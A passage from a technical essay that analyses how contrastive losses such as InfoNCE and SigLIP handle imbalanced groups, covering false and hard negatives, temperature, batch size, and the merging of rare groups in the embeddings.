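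Maritn and Ogbuokiri (2026) argue in *Reducing Representation Bias through Fairness-Driven Sampling in Contrastive Learning* that random sampling can amplify bias because over-represented groups dominate the pairs. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) adds that items from a rare class often have common-class negatives nearby, which strengthens their gradient in a loss similar to InfoNCE.

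### What knowing the group is worth

The earlier example, in which gender ruled out half the candidates, extends to groups of unequal size. This is arithmetic on an idealised loss, not an experiment, and it assumes that both views always reveal the group. An encoder that knows only the group cuts the $N$ candidates to about $pN$. Separating the groups has lowered the loss by

$$\ln N-\ln(pN)=\ln\frac{1}{p}$$

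The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

| Group sizes | Reduction for minority anchors | Reduction for majority anchors | Average over all anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 20% / 80% | 1.61 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 5% / 95% | 3.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 1% / 99% | 4.61 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The average reward is $p\ln\frac{1}{p}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1}{1-p}$, which is the entropy of the attribute, a measure of how uncertain its value is before it is observed. Entropy is highest when the groups are equal in size, so equal group sizes do not remove the reward for encoding the attribute. Going from 5%/95% to 50%/50% more than triples the average reward, although it spreads the reward evenly instead of concentrating it on the minority.

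Balancing a dataset can still be useful. The arithmetic concerns whether an attribute can be read from the embeddings, while balancing is mainly a way to change what the attribute is associated with. This fits what Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found when they rebalanced CLIP's data, which reduced bias but left gender about as recognisable as before.

The reward is smaller if the encoder already represents a correlate. Suppose half the photos show women, and gender can be guessed from hair length with 90% accuracy for both women and men. Once the encoder represents hair length, adding gender lowers the loss by only 0.33, the conditional entropy of gender given hair length. At 99% accuracy, the reduction would be 0.06. Training would then do little to make the encoder represent gender separately, but a probe could still recover gender from hair length almost perfectly.

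In image-text training, the reward also depends on the captions. If a quarter of captions reveal the person's gender and the rest give no hint of it, the average reward for encoding gender in a balanced dataset is a quarter of 0.69, or 0.17. The model would still be rewarded for encoding correlates that the other captions mention, such as clothing.

The problem also occurs beyond images. According to *FairContrast* (2025), a contrastive loss applied to tabular data with no explicit mitigation can unintentionally separate people by sensitive attribute.

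### Who gets the finer detail

After an encoder has separated the groups, it still has to tell the members of each group apart. In a batch of 1,024 candidates split 5% to 95%, a minority anchor has about 51 candidates left and a remaining loss of 3.94 nats, while a majority anchor has about 973 candidates and a loss of 6.88 nats. Learning finer distinctions, such as those between similar faces, can therefore reduce the loss much more for majority anchors, and there are 19 times as many of them. As a result, the encoder is likely to learn more of the features that distinguish members of the majority from each other.

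A speech experiment in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* supports the first step of this argument. The encoder was trained on recordings of 251 people reading aloud to distinguish the sound that came next from a set of negatives. Although its training objective did not include identifying speakers, a linear probe could identify the speaker 97.4% of the time, close to the 98.5% of a network trained with speaker labels. The researchers also varied the negatives and measured how well a probe could identify phones, the individual sounds of speech.

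| Source of the negatives | Mixed speakers | Same speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor's own recording allowed | 64.6% | 65.5% |
| Anchor's own recording excluded | 57.3% | 64.6% |

When the negatives came from other recordings by various speakers, the encoder could often find the positive from the voice alone, and it learned the phones less well. Using negatives from the same speaker removed that shortcut and raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. If we treat speakers as analogous to groups, a minority anchor in a mostly majority batch resembles the mixed-speaker case. But the experiment changed the negatives for every anchor and did not compare common speakers with rare ones.

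The similarity score that minimises InfoNCE does not depend on the number of negatives, and an encoder that reached it would represent as much detail for the minority as for the majority. A gap in detail could arise only because real encoders always have limited capacity, data and training time, and we cannot predict the size of that gap from the arithmetic.

### The ideal similarity score

That ideal score also helps to explain what contrastive training does with the frequency of a word. Take an image $x$ and $N$ candidate captions $y_1,\ldots,y_N$. One caption comes from $p(y\mid x)$, the distribution of captions that go with this image, and the others come from $p(y)$, the distribution of captions in general. By Bayes' rule, the probability that caption $i$ is the real one is

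$$\frac{p(y_i\mid x)\prod_{l\neq i}p(y_l)}{\sum_j p(y_j\mid x)\prod_{l\neq j}p(y_l)}=\frac{p(y_i\mid x)/p(y_i)}{\sum_j p(y_j\mid x)/p(y_j)}$$

No encoder can do better than to reproduce these probabilities. The encoder's own probabilities are $e^{g(x,y_i)}/\sum_j e^{g(x,y_j)}$, where $g$ is the similarity divided by the temperature. The two match for every set of candidates when

$$g(x,y)=\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}+c(x)$$

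Statisticians call the logarithm pointwise mutual information. It is positive when the image and the caption occur together more often than chance would predict. The term $c(x)$ can be any number that depends only on the image, because it adds the same amount to every candidate's score. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) notes that InfoNCE learns the ratio only up to a multiplicative constant. CLIP's loss also scores candidate images for each caption, which rules out a term that varies with the image. In *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) accordingly give CLIP's ideal score as pointwise mutual information plus a fixed constant.

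Dividing by $p(y)$ cancels a word's raw frequency. Suppose "man" appears in 6% of captions and "woman" in 2%. For a photo unrelated to either word, $p(y\mid x)$ equals $p(y)$, so the ratio is 1 for both and the ideal encoder scores them equally. Uesaka and colleagues have to add the logarithm of each class's frequency back in to build a good classifier from these scores, a step that ordinary zero-shot classification doesn't include.

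A default towards the more common group, such as the preference for "men" on random images in published SigLIP models, therefore needs another cause. At the optimum, an encoder prefers "man" on image $x$ only if

$$\frac{p(\text{man}\mid x)}{p(\text{woman}\mid x)}>\frac{p(\text{man})}{p(\text{woman})}$$

With the invented numbers, captions for photos like $x$ would have to mention "man" more than three times as often as "woman". This could happen for photos of machinery if their captions mention men especially often. It can't happen for all photos, because the ratio $p(y\mid x)/p(y)$ for every word averages exactly 1 over the training images. If the ratio is above 1 on some images, it must be below 1 on others.

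Another possible cause is that real encoders don't reach the optimum. Uesaka and colleagues note that the optimisation is difficult and that a score is limited by having to be the product of two embeddings. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proves that embeddings can reproduce pointwise mutual information exactly if the data are smooth enough, a condition it calls "somewhat strict". Rare words also appear in fewer training pairs, so the encoder has less data from which to learn their scores.

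The cancellation depends on where the negatives come from. The denominator is the distribution of the negatives, which equals $p(y)$ only because training draws them at random. In the earlier "nurse" example, random negatives gave a ratio of 1.5 for a woman and 0.5 for a man. If all the negatives came from the anchor's own gender, the ratio would be 1 for both, so gender would no longer help match the caption. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) uses demographic-based sampling in face recognition and describes this sampling as previously unexplored in supervised contrastive training.

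### What changes under SigLIP's loss

If $p_{\text{pos}}$ is the share of image-caption pairings that are real, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* gives the ideal score for SigLIP's type of loss as

$$g(x,y)=\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}+\log\frac{p_{\text{pos}}}{1-p_{\text{pos}}}$$

A word's frequency cancels here too, but the constant is now fixed. In a batch of 32,768 pairs it is about −10.4, and the bias term $b$, which Zhai and colleagues initialize at −10, can absorb it.

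SigLIP's loss still rewards encoding a group. Without any information, an encoder does best by giving every pairing a probability of $1/N$, for a loss of about $\ln N+1$ per image. If it encodes the group, it can give pairings within the group a probability of $1/(pN)$ and all others a probability of zero, which lowers the loss to about $\ln(pN)+1$. The reduction is again $\ln(1/p)$, or 3.00 nats when $p$ is 5%. More generally, *Poly-View Contrastive Learning* (2024) shows that SigLIP's loss is a bound on mutual information, as InfoNCE is.

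In InfoNCE, the total push from the negatives cannot exceed $1/\tau$, so having many majority negatives reduces the push from each minority negative. In SigLIP, more majority negatives increase the total push without weakening the push from any other negative. It is unclear whether this helps or harms small groups, since they still contribute a small part of the total.

### False negatives

Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020) studied the effect of false negatives in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*. A randomly drawn negative belongs to the anchor's class with probability equal to that class's share of the data. If 10% of photos show nurses, about a tenth of the negatives for a photo of a nurse will also show nurses.

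False negatives could reward group features directly. When two images of nurses are treated as a negative pair, the encoder can't separate them by the features that mark both as nurses. It must use features that differ between them, which may be gender, age or skin tone. This follows from the loss, but it doesn't show how much of the gender information in an encoder comes from such pairs.

Chuang and colleagues correct for false negatives without knowing which ones they are. Let $\eta$ be the assumed share of the anchor's class and $K$ the number of negatives. In the denominator of the loss, they replace the sum over negatives with $K$ times

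$$G=\frac{1}{1-\eta}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{s_i/\tau}-\eta\,e^{s_+/\tau}\right]$$

A share $\eta$ of the negatives comes from the anchor's class. The correction uses the positive to estimate what these negatives contribute to the average over all negatives, subtracts that estimate, and scales up the remainder. A lower limit keeps $G$ positive. The correction raised SimCLR's accuracy on STL10, a set of object photos, by 4.26 percentage points. The researchers warned that their method might share the biases of standard contrastive learning because training still samples majority groups more often. They left the question to future work.

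A single value of $\eta$ for all anchors fits poorly when classes differ in size. In *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained on chest X-rays and their reports. Each of the common findings appears in 10% to 25% of the reports. With a batch size of 64, an anchor with one of these findings would have roughly 6 to 16 false negatives, while one with a rare finding might have none. The researchers used a language model to estimate how common each report sentence was and adjusted the correction accordingly.

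| Correction | Classifying common findings (AUC, higher is better) | Median rank of the right match in retrieval (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 115 |
| Fixed, η = 0.05 | 0.80 | 104 |
| Fixed, η = 0.1 | 0.85 | 111 |
| Adjusted to each sentence | 0.86 | 104 |

AUC is the probability that an image with the finding scores higher than one without it. The retrieval test used rare sentences. Raising the fixed correction from 0.05 to 0.1 improved classification of common findings but worsened retrieval for rare ones. This weakly supports the idea that negatives from the same class teach fine distinctions, because cancelling more of them reduced performance on a fine-grained task. However, the model with no correction had the most such negatives and was the worst at retrieval. The groups here are also medical findings, not groups of patients.

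*A Self-Supervised Learning Pipeline for Demographically Fair Facial Attribute Classification* (Ramachandran and Rattani, 2024) argues that false negatives amplify bias when a dataset has fewer than 200,000 images, because false negatives are more likely in smaller datasets. This reasoning seems wrong for classes that make up a fixed share of the data. If half the faces are women, half the negatives for a woman's face will be women whether the dataset has 200,000 images or 200 million. A small dataset would matter if it were less varied, or if it contained many photos of the same people.

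### Hard negatives and worst-group accuracy

The softmax weights already favour hard negatives, and training depends on this. In a SigLIP-style model with batches of about 16,000, Zhai and colleagues found that training on only the hardest negatives almost maintained accuracy, while training on only the easiest ones did not work at all. Wang and Liu tried a loss that pushes all negatives equally, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 83.3% to 74.8%. Applying the same loss to only the 4,095 nearest negatives raised it to 84.8%.

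*Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (2020) samples close negatives more often. This is risky because the closest negatives are also the most likely to be false negatives. On STL10, hard sampling worked best when combined with the correction for false negatives.

Hard negatives should reward an encoder for using features other than the ones it already relies on. Suppose an encoder has learned to rely on the background of bird photos. For a waterbird on water, a landbird on land is an easy negative because the background already separates the two. A landbird on water is a hard negative, and the encoder needs features of the bird itself to push it away. Similarly, if an encoder relies on gender, a hard negative is someone of the same gender, so giving such negatives extra weight should reward features other than gender.

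Jang and Wang, in *Difficulty-based Sampling for Debiased Contrastive Representation Learning*, tested a method based on this idea. They trained a second encoder to be deliberately biased, using a loss that concentrates on easy negatives. If $D_{\text{main}}$ and $D_{\text{biased}}$ are a negative's distances from the anchor in the two encoders, scaled to be comparable, its weight in the main encoder's loss is

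$$w=1+\frac{D_{\text{main}}}{D_{\text{main}}+D_{\text{biased}}}$$

A negative that only the biased encoder confuses with the anchor gets a weight close to 2. The method needs no group labels. In the comparison below, a linear probe predicted whether annotators called a celebrity attractive and whether a bird was a waterbird. On the CelebA faces, Jang and Wang identify attractive men as the group with the worst accuracy.

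| Training method | CelebA, all | CelebA, worst group | Waterbirds, all | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 78.6% | 44.3% | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Corrected for false negatives | 77.1% | 45.0% | 65.8% | 4.5% |
| Corrected, with hard-negative sampling | 76.1% | 52.1% | 69.3% | 5.3% |
| Jang and Wang's weighting | 78.1% | 57.4% | 76.9% | 31.6% |

Correcting for false negatives hardly changed worst-group accuracy on CelebA's face images. Adding hard-negative sampling raised it by about 7 points, and Jang and Wang's weighting raised it by another 5. (Their text reports an almost sixfold improvement over hard-negative sampling on CelebA, but that figure is for Waterbirds.) These results are the most direct evidence that the treatment of negatives affects groups of people unequally, and they suggest that hard negatives matter more than false ones.

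A linear probe can learn correlations in its own training data, so the gaps may not be entirely due to the encoder. A worst-group accuracy of zero on Waterbirds suggests that the probe relied almost entirely on the background. Attractiveness is also subjective, and annotators may have labeled it differently for men and women.

The results on two tables of personal records are less consistent. Jang and Wang measured the gap in a classifier's accuracy between groups. With hard-negative sampling, the gap was 0.132 by gender when predicting income and 0.198 by race when predicting rearrest, almost the same as the 0.136 and 0.195 with the false-negative correction alone. Their own weighting reduced the gaps to 0.104 and 0.113.

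### Temperature

The temperature determines how quickly the push shifts from one group to another as the encoder separates them. Suppose a dataset is split 5% to 95% between two groups, and negatives from the anchor's own group are on average 0.2 more similar to it than negatives from the other group. If all negatives within each group are equally similar to the anchor, the formula gives these figures for the share of the push that falls on the anchor's own group.

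| Temperature | Push on a minority anchor from its own group | Push on a majority anchor from its own group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 98% |
| 0.07 | 48% | 99.7% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% |

At a temperature of 0.5, which Jang and Wang used, the majority still supplies 93% of the push on a minority anchor, so training keeps moving the groups apart. At 0.01, the lowest that CLIP's training allowed, a gap of 0.2 is more than enough for all the remaining push to come from within the group. Lower temperatures should therefore produce less separation between groups and more detail within small ones. This is still a prediction, but it agrees with Robinson and colleagues' finding that a high temperature favoured colour, the easy feature, over shape and texture.

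A low temperature can push similar items apart, because the nearest negatives are often false ones. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) and Wang and Liu both describe a dilemma between spreading embeddings out and keeping similar items close. Wang and Liu tested temperatures of 0.07, 0.3 and 1.0 on 100 classes of ImageNet photos. The average similarity of two images from the same class rose from 0.09 to 0.38 and then 0.46, while accuracy rose from 71.5% to 75.1% and then fell to 63.6%. These tests measured object classes, so they don't show which temperature would be best for small groups of people.

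### Batch size

In the idealised arithmetic, a larger batch doesn't change the reward for encoding a group, but it raises the total reward available from other features. With $N$ candidates, an encoder can lower the loss by at most $\ln N$, which is 5.5 nats for 256 candidates and 10.4 for 32,768. Encoding gender in a balanced dataset lowers the loss by 0.69 nats in both cases, so its share of the possible reduction falls from 12% to 7%.

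For very small groups, the batch size also determines whether the loss rewards features that distinguish members of the same group. With 64 candidates, an anchor from a group that makes up 1% of the data has a 53% chance of having no negatives from its own group. In that case, recognising the group is enough to identify the positive. With 32,768 candidates, about 328 negatives come from the anchor's group, and the model must also distinguish the positive from them.

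Zhai and colleagues similarly expected larger batches to improve a multilingual SigLIP by giving each caption more negatives in its own language, but they saw no clear improvement beyond 32,000 pairs. When they increased the batch from 32,000 to 240,000, accuracy at finding the right image for a caption stayed about the same in English (46.2% and 46.6%) but fell in Hindi (from 8.5% to 7.3%) and Chinese (from 32.5% to 23.7%). The average over 36 languages fell from 34.9% to 32.7%.

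This measured difference between groups appeared as the batch grew, although the groups are languages, not people in photos. It is contrary to the prediction that larger batches help small groups. The negatives may not be the cause, because all the models saw 30 billion examples, so those with larger batches updated their weights fewer times.

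## Why small groups can merge with similar larger ones

In experiments, the embeddings of a rare group often move towards those of a similar, more common group. This is called group merging, and some papers call it representation harm. It happens even though recognising an anchor's group lowers the anchor's loss most when that group is rare, which might be expected to place rare groups far from all the others.

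Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues ran the main controlled test in *An Investigation of Representation and Allocation Harms in Contrastive Learning* (2023). They used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training photos in each of ten classes, and cut one class to 50 photos (1%). They trained a SimCLR encoder on the reduced dataset and compared it with one trained on the balanced original. They repeated this for each class, with ten runs.

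### Closer to trucks, no closer to horses

For an encoder $f$, let $x_{l,i}$ be photo $i$ of class $l$ and $n_l$ the number of test photos in that class. The average distance between classes $l$ and $m$ is

$$D_f(l,m)=\frac{1}{n_l n_m}\sum_{i=1}^{n_l}\sum_{j=1}^{n_m}\Big(1-\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x_{l,i}),f(x_{m,j})\big)\Big)$$

Maity and colleagues measure merging by dividing this distance in the encoder that saw few photos of one class by the distance in the balanced encoder. A ratio below 1 means that making one class rare brought the two closer together.

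When automobiles were rare, the average distance between automobiles and trucks fell by 22% (a ratio of 0.78). When trucks were rare, it fell by 17% (0.83). For deer and horses, the ratio was 0.85 when horses were rare but 0.95 when deer were rare. Maity and colleagues also show that the movement was selective. Rare automobiles moved slightly towards ships (0.91) and airplanes (0.94), but stayed about as far from deer and horses as before (1.01 for both).

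"Merging" is a strong word for changes of this size. If automobiles and trucks had an average similarity of 0.20 in the balanced encoder, a ratio of 0.78 would raise it to 0.38, which still leaves plenty of room to tell them apart. When one of the four vehicle classes, deer or horses was the rare class, the average distance between two of its photos also stayed the same or grew by up to 15%.

SimSiam, the related method without negatives, gave similar results: 0.83 and 0.88 for automobiles and trucks, and 0.83 for deer and horses. So the choice of negatives can't fully explain merging. A better candidate is what the two halves of a positive pair have in common.

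### Why a rare group moves towards its neighbour

Maity and colleagues use a stochastic block model, a standard model of random networks, to explain why groups merge. Each item belongs to group $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, and a link joins an item of group $k$ to an item of group $j$ with probability $\alpha_{kj}$. Linked items act as positive pairs. The model also assumes that the encoder can place each item anywhere on a sphere, which ignores the limits of real encoders.

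The researchers prove that as the number of items grows, the best solution gives every item in group $k$ the same embedding, $h_k$. These group embeddings minimise

$$-\sum_k \pi_k\sum_j w_{kj}\,\frac{h_k\cdot h_j}{\tau}+\sum_k\pi_k\log\sum_j\pi_j\,e^{h_k\cdot h_j/\tau},\qquad w_{kj}=\frac{\pi_j\,\alpha_{kj}}{\sum_i\pi_i\,\alpha_{ki}}$$

The first term pulls linked groups together, and the second pushes all groups apart. The weight $w_{kj}$ is the share of group $k$'s links that lead to group $j$, and it depends on the size of group $j$.

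In an invented example, two items from the same group are linked with probability 0.8, and an item from group 1 is linked to an item from group 2 with probability 0.4. A third group has no links to the other two. If the three groups are equally large, a third of group 1's links lead to group 2. If group 1 shrinks to 1% of the data and the other two share the rest equally, 96% of its links lead to group 2, so most of the pull on group 1 comes from group 2. If groups 1 and 2 had no links to each other, nothing would pull group 1 towards group 2, however small group 1 became.

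In SimCLR, the positive for a photo of an automobile is always another crop of the same photo. The links between groups represent crops that could have come from either class, such as a close-up of a wheel. If a dataset has 100 times as many trucks as automobiles, a wheel crop will nearly always be paired with another crop of a truck, so training moves the representations of wheels towards those of trucks. Training also pulls the other crops of an automobile towards its wheels, and therefore towards trucks.

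Maity and colleagues simulated three groups and linked only the first two to each other. They shrank the first group from 64 items to 4.

| Items in group 1 | Similarity of groups 1 and 2 (linked) | Similarity of groups 2 and 3 (not linked) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.52 | −0.87 |
| 16 | 0.70 | −0.99 |
| 4 | 0.83 | −1.00 |

On the distance measure from the CIFAR-10 test, these similarities for the linked groups correspond to ratios of 0.63 and 0.35. (The paper gives 0.48 for the first, which doesn't match the similarities it reports.) As group 1 shrank, the two groups without links moved to opposite sides of the sphere.

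The limiting objective gives a more extreme result. With a link probability of 0.4 between the first two groups, their embeddings became identical once group 1 made up less than 1/64 of the data (about 1.6%). With a probability of 0.1, the embeddings didn't merge even when group 1 was extremely rare.

As group 1 shrinks, the share $w_{12}$ approaches 100% for any link probability above zero, so it can't explain this difference by itself. Group 2's links to group 1 also exert a pull, which is roughly proportional to the link probability. When that probability is low, the pushes between groups can keep the two apart.

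In the CIFAR-10 test, the rare class made up 0.1% of the photos, far below the 1.6% at which the simulated groups became identical. But its distance from the most similar class fell by at most 22%. The link probabilities between real classes are unknown and may be low. A real encoder can also recognise an automobile using shapes and textures learned from other classes, whereas the block model has no such features. The block model is therefore better at explaining why the classes move closer together than at predicting how far they move.

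### How much merging costs a classifier

Maity and colleagues used mediation analysis to test whether merging causes mistakes. They split the effect of making a class rare into the part that comes through changes in the embeddings and the part that comes from training the linear probe on few examples of that class.

They trained three classifiers for each class. Take automobiles, and let $P_{TM}$ be the share of automobile photos that a classifier labels as trucks. $T$ is 1 if the probe's training data had few automobiles and 0 if they were balanced, and $M$ is the same for the encoder's training data. Then

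$$\underbrace{P_{11}-P_{00}}_{0.80}=\underbrace{(P_{11}-P_{01})}_{0.74}+\underbrace{(P_{01}-P_{00})}_{0.06}$$

When automobiles were rare in both stages, the share of automobiles that the classifier mistook for trucks rose by 80 percentage points. By this calculation, only 6 of those points came through the embeddings. Most of the increase came from the probe, which had only seven or eight automobile photos to learn from.

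The figure of 6 points could understate the role of the embeddings. The researchers didn't report the fourth combination, a probe trained on few automobiles on top of a balanced encoder. If that probe did much better than the same kind of probe on the imbalanced encoder, the embeddings would have a larger role. The two causes may reinforce each other, and this calculation counts any such interaction as part of the probe's effect.

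A developer can often collect a balanced set of labels for the probe but can't control the encoder's training data, so the relevant comparison is $P_{01}-P_{00}$. The next table gives the accuracy lost on each rare class when the probe's training data were balanced, and how much of that loss came from mistaking the rare class for the similar one.

| Rare class | Similar class | Distance ratio | Accuracy lost (points) | Mistaken for the similar class (points) |
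|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | Truck | 0.78 | 9.5 | 6.2 |
| Truck | Automobile | 0.83 | 7.9 | 4.5 |
| Horse | Deer | 0.85 | 12.8 | 5.6 |
| Ship | Airplane | 0.89 | 11.8 | 5.6 |
| Airplane | Ship | 0.94 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| Deer | Horse | 0.95 | 15.5 | 5.5 |

Every rare class lost at least 7.9 points of accuracy, even when the probe's data was balanced.

It's less clear that merging with the most similar class caused the loss of accuracy. Deer lost the most accuracy although they moved least towards horses. About 8 of the 15.5 points must have come from deer being misclassified as birds, cats, dogs and frogs, because the other errors don't account for the full drop. An encoder that has seen only 50 deer may have learned less about deer, which would lower accuracy without moving them towards any particular class. The mediation analysis measures everything that changed in the embeddings, so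 it can't separate the two explanations.

Maity and colleagues point out that the dog class was affected least by being rare, and suggest that this is because it has few links to other classes. This is surprising because CIFAR-10 also contains cats, which seem similar to dogs.

Boosted contrastive learning, a method for imbalanced data that doesn't need class labels, provides better evidence of a connection between merging and errors. It raised the distance ratio from 0.78 to 0.83 for rare automobiles and from 0.83 to 0.90 for rare trucks. The accuracy lost through the embeddings fell from 9.5 to 5.3 points for automobiles and from 7.9 to 3.7 points for trucks. Less merging went with fewer errors, but about half the loss remained. These losses are compatible with the claim that self-supervised learning copes better with imbalance than supervised learning, since a method can do better and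 still perform poorly on rare classes.

### Female attorneys and female paralegals

The CIFAR-10 test is about objects. To study groups of people, Maity and colleagues used about 400,000 English online biographies covering 28 occupations, with gender inferred from pronouns. They trained a text encoder with SimCSE, a contrastive method that makes a positive pair by processing the same text twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off each time.

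Let $g$ be the less common gender in occupation $l$ and $g'$ the other gender. For a related occupation $m$, their measure is

$$\frac{D(l_g,\,m_g)}{D(l_g,\,l_{g'})}$$

A value below 1 means that the less common gender in an occupation is closer to people of the same gender in another occupation than to colleagues of the other gender. The value was 0.94 for female attorneys and paralegals, so female attorneys were closer to female paralegals than to male attorneys. It was 0.95 for both female surgeons and dentists and female architects and interior designers. The pattern also occurred for men, with male physicians closer to male surgeons than to female physicians (0.96).

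These gaps are small. On the same scale, where the distance from female to male attorneys is 1, Maity and colleagues report an average distance of 0.95 between two female attorneys. Female attorneys are therefore about as close to female paralegals as to each other, and only slightly further from male attorneys. Female surgeons are an average of 0.96 from each other and 0.95 from female dentists.

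Rarity is also a doubtful explanation for the attorneys, because about 38% of them are women. It fits the surgeons better, because 15% of them are women. If the encoder's input included pronouns, two biographies of women would share words such as "she" and "her", which could bring them closer regardless of group size. The CIFAR-10 test controlled for such similarity by comparing each encoder with a balanced one. The researchers considered a balanced version of the biographies infeasible, so this experiment shows how close the groups are but not whether imbalance brought them together.

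A classifier trained on the embeddings may not reproduce this closeness. Maity and colleagues trained one to predict occupation, weighting the biographies so that both genders counted equally within each occupation. Its mistakes on surgeons matched the pattern in the embeddings. It tended to confuse female surgeons with dentists and male surgeons with physicians, although its accuracy on surgeons was similar for both genders. The attorney pattern did not appear in its predictions. The researchers suggest that the classifier used only features relevant to occupation, while the distance measure counts all features.

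The clearest case of a rare group being mistaken for a common one involved paralegals, who made up about 0.4% of the biographies, and attorneys, who made up 8.3%. The classifier recognised only 14% of female paralegals and 11% of male ones, and labelled 66% of the women and 61% of the men as attorneys, so the problem had little to do with gender. It came partly from how the classifier was trained, because giving all occupations equal weight in training reduced it.

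### When rare groups merge with each other

Rare groups can also merge with each other, even when they have little in common. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024) credits this finding, called minority collapse, to a 2021 study of ordinary classifiers by Fang and colleagues. Above a certain level of imbalance, the best solution for such a classifier treats all the rare classes identically.

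*Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a family of contrastive losses that includes InfoNCE. When there is one common class and two or more equally rare ones, a large enough common class makes the optimal embeddings of all the rare classes identical, pointing in exactly the opposite direction to the common class. For InfoNCE, a common-class share of 92.9% is enough, whatever the number of rare classes or negatives. For other losses in the family, the threshold varies by loss and can depend on the number of negatives.

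The researchers tested this on 2,700 photos of one CIFAR-10 class and 150 photos of each of two others. The embeddings of the two rare classes had a similarity of at least 0.9999 to each other and about −1 to the common class. The common class made up 90% of the photos, which is below the proven threshold, so collapse can happen at smaller imbalances than the proof covers. When the shares were 50%, 25% and 25%, the two smaller classes stayed separate, with a similarity of −0.05 or −0.21 depending on how the researchers drew the negatives. Three classes of equal size would have a similarity of −0.5 to one another.

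Unlike Maity and colleagues' model, this one has no links between classes. The rare classes merge because the common class dominates the loss, so separating the rare ones would reduce the loss only slightly.

The result may not carry over to SimCLR or CLIP. In the experiment, any two photos with the same class label formed a positive pair, whereas SimCLR treats them as negatives, so its loss pushes them apart. The version of InfoNCE that Nguyen and colleagues analysed also has no temperature parameter, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1. At the much lower temperatures common in practice, the loss would strongly push apart two rare classes with nearly identical embeddings.

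Mildenberger, Hager and colleagues (2025) found another kind of collapse in *A Tale of Two Classes*. They studied supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together the embeddings of images with the same label. On photos of two kinds of plants, accuracy fell from 93.7% with equal classes to 56.2% when one class made up 5% of the photos, and to 54.4% at 1%, where guessing would give 50%. All the embeddings had gathered in one small region, so the rare class merged with the common one whether or not they looked alike.

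Accuracy at 1% recovered to 85.4% when the researchers used labels only for the rare class and treated each photo of the common class separately, as SimCLR does. This suggests that the collapse came from pulling the whole common class together, which SimCLR doesn't do.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* that weighting examples by the inverse of their class's size makes the angles between all classes equal again at the minimum of the loss. This supports the idea that group sizes distort the embeddings. Their proof covers contrastive losses, but the weighting requires class labels, which contrastive pretraining normally lacks.

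Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data*, follow the training of a small transformer on artificial data without class labels. If feature $j$ appears with relative frequency $\epsilon_j$, and the most common feature with $\epsilon_{\max}$, the weight that neurons give to feature $j$ scales with

$$\frac{\epsilon_j}{\epsilon_{\max}}$$

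A feature that appears half as often therefore gets about half the weight. As the imbalance grows, the theorems also guarantee fewer neurons that respond to only one feature and allow more that respond to a mixture. A rare class could lose accuracy this way even without a similar class to merge with, as may have happened to the deer.

Liao and colleagues also tested real images, using versions of standard datasets in which some classes were rarer than others. When the largest class in CIFAR-100 had 10 times as many photos as the smallest, a linear probe was 2.5 points more accurate on the most common fifth of the 100 classes than on the rarest fifth. With 100 times as many, the gap was 7.1 points. Temporarily switching off the neurons with the smallest weights during training, which increases the loss on photos with rare features, reduced that gap to 4.4 points. On CIFAR-10 at the same imbalance,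 it barely changed the gap (5.7 and 5.6 points).

### Distinct from the majority, blurred within the minority

Recognising a rare group lowers the loss most for that group's anchors, as calculated earlier, but it may barely lower the average loss over the whole dataset, so the group can still merge with a similar larger one. Suppose an encoder already recognises road vehicles and could also learn to tell automobiles from trucks. In balanced CIFAR-10, this would lower the loss by 0.69 nats for each automobile or truck, or 0.14 on average over all photos. With only 50 automobiles, it would lower the loss by 4.6 nats for each automobile but by only 0.01 for each truck. The average over all photos would then be about 0.006, less than a twentieth of the balanced figure.

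Gender usually divides the whole dataset, and encoding an even split can lower the average loss by up to 0.69 nats. Suppose female surgeons make up 0.5% of the data and female dentists 1.5%. Telling these two groups apart would lower the average loss by only about 0.01 nats. An encoder with limited capacity or training time would therefore learn gender well before it learned to separate the two groups.

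A sensitive attribute can thus remain easy to read from the embeddings while distinctions within the smaller group become smaller. Nguyen and colleagues' result is an extreme case, in which the common class is as far as possible from the rare ones and the rare ones are identical to each other. The surgeons in the biographies fit the same pattern, though there is no balanced comparison for them.

For photos of people, this predicts that an encoder trained mostly on one ethnic group would separate that group from everyone else more reliably than it would separate the smaller groups from each other. A probe that only distinguishes the majority from the rest could then score well even if the encoder confused the smaller groups with each other. The extensions from 2025 and 2026 tested plants, animals, everyday objects and medical scans, so this prediction still needs a controlled test on people.

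## Whether the contrastive loss is worse than other ways of training

If most of the nurses in a photo collection are women, any network trained on it could learn to associate nurses with women. To attribute a bias to the contrastive loss, researchers need to train a second network on the same images with a different loss and find that it has less of the bias. They usually compare against supervised training, in which the network predicts labels that people have assigned.

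Other self-supervised methods, which also train without labels, are a more informative comparison. SimSiam, BYOL and DINO still use two altered views of each photo, but no negatives. They train the network to predict its output for one view from its output for the other. Masked-image methods such as MAE and BEiT hide part of an image and train the network to predict the hidden part, so they use neither positive pairs nor negatives.

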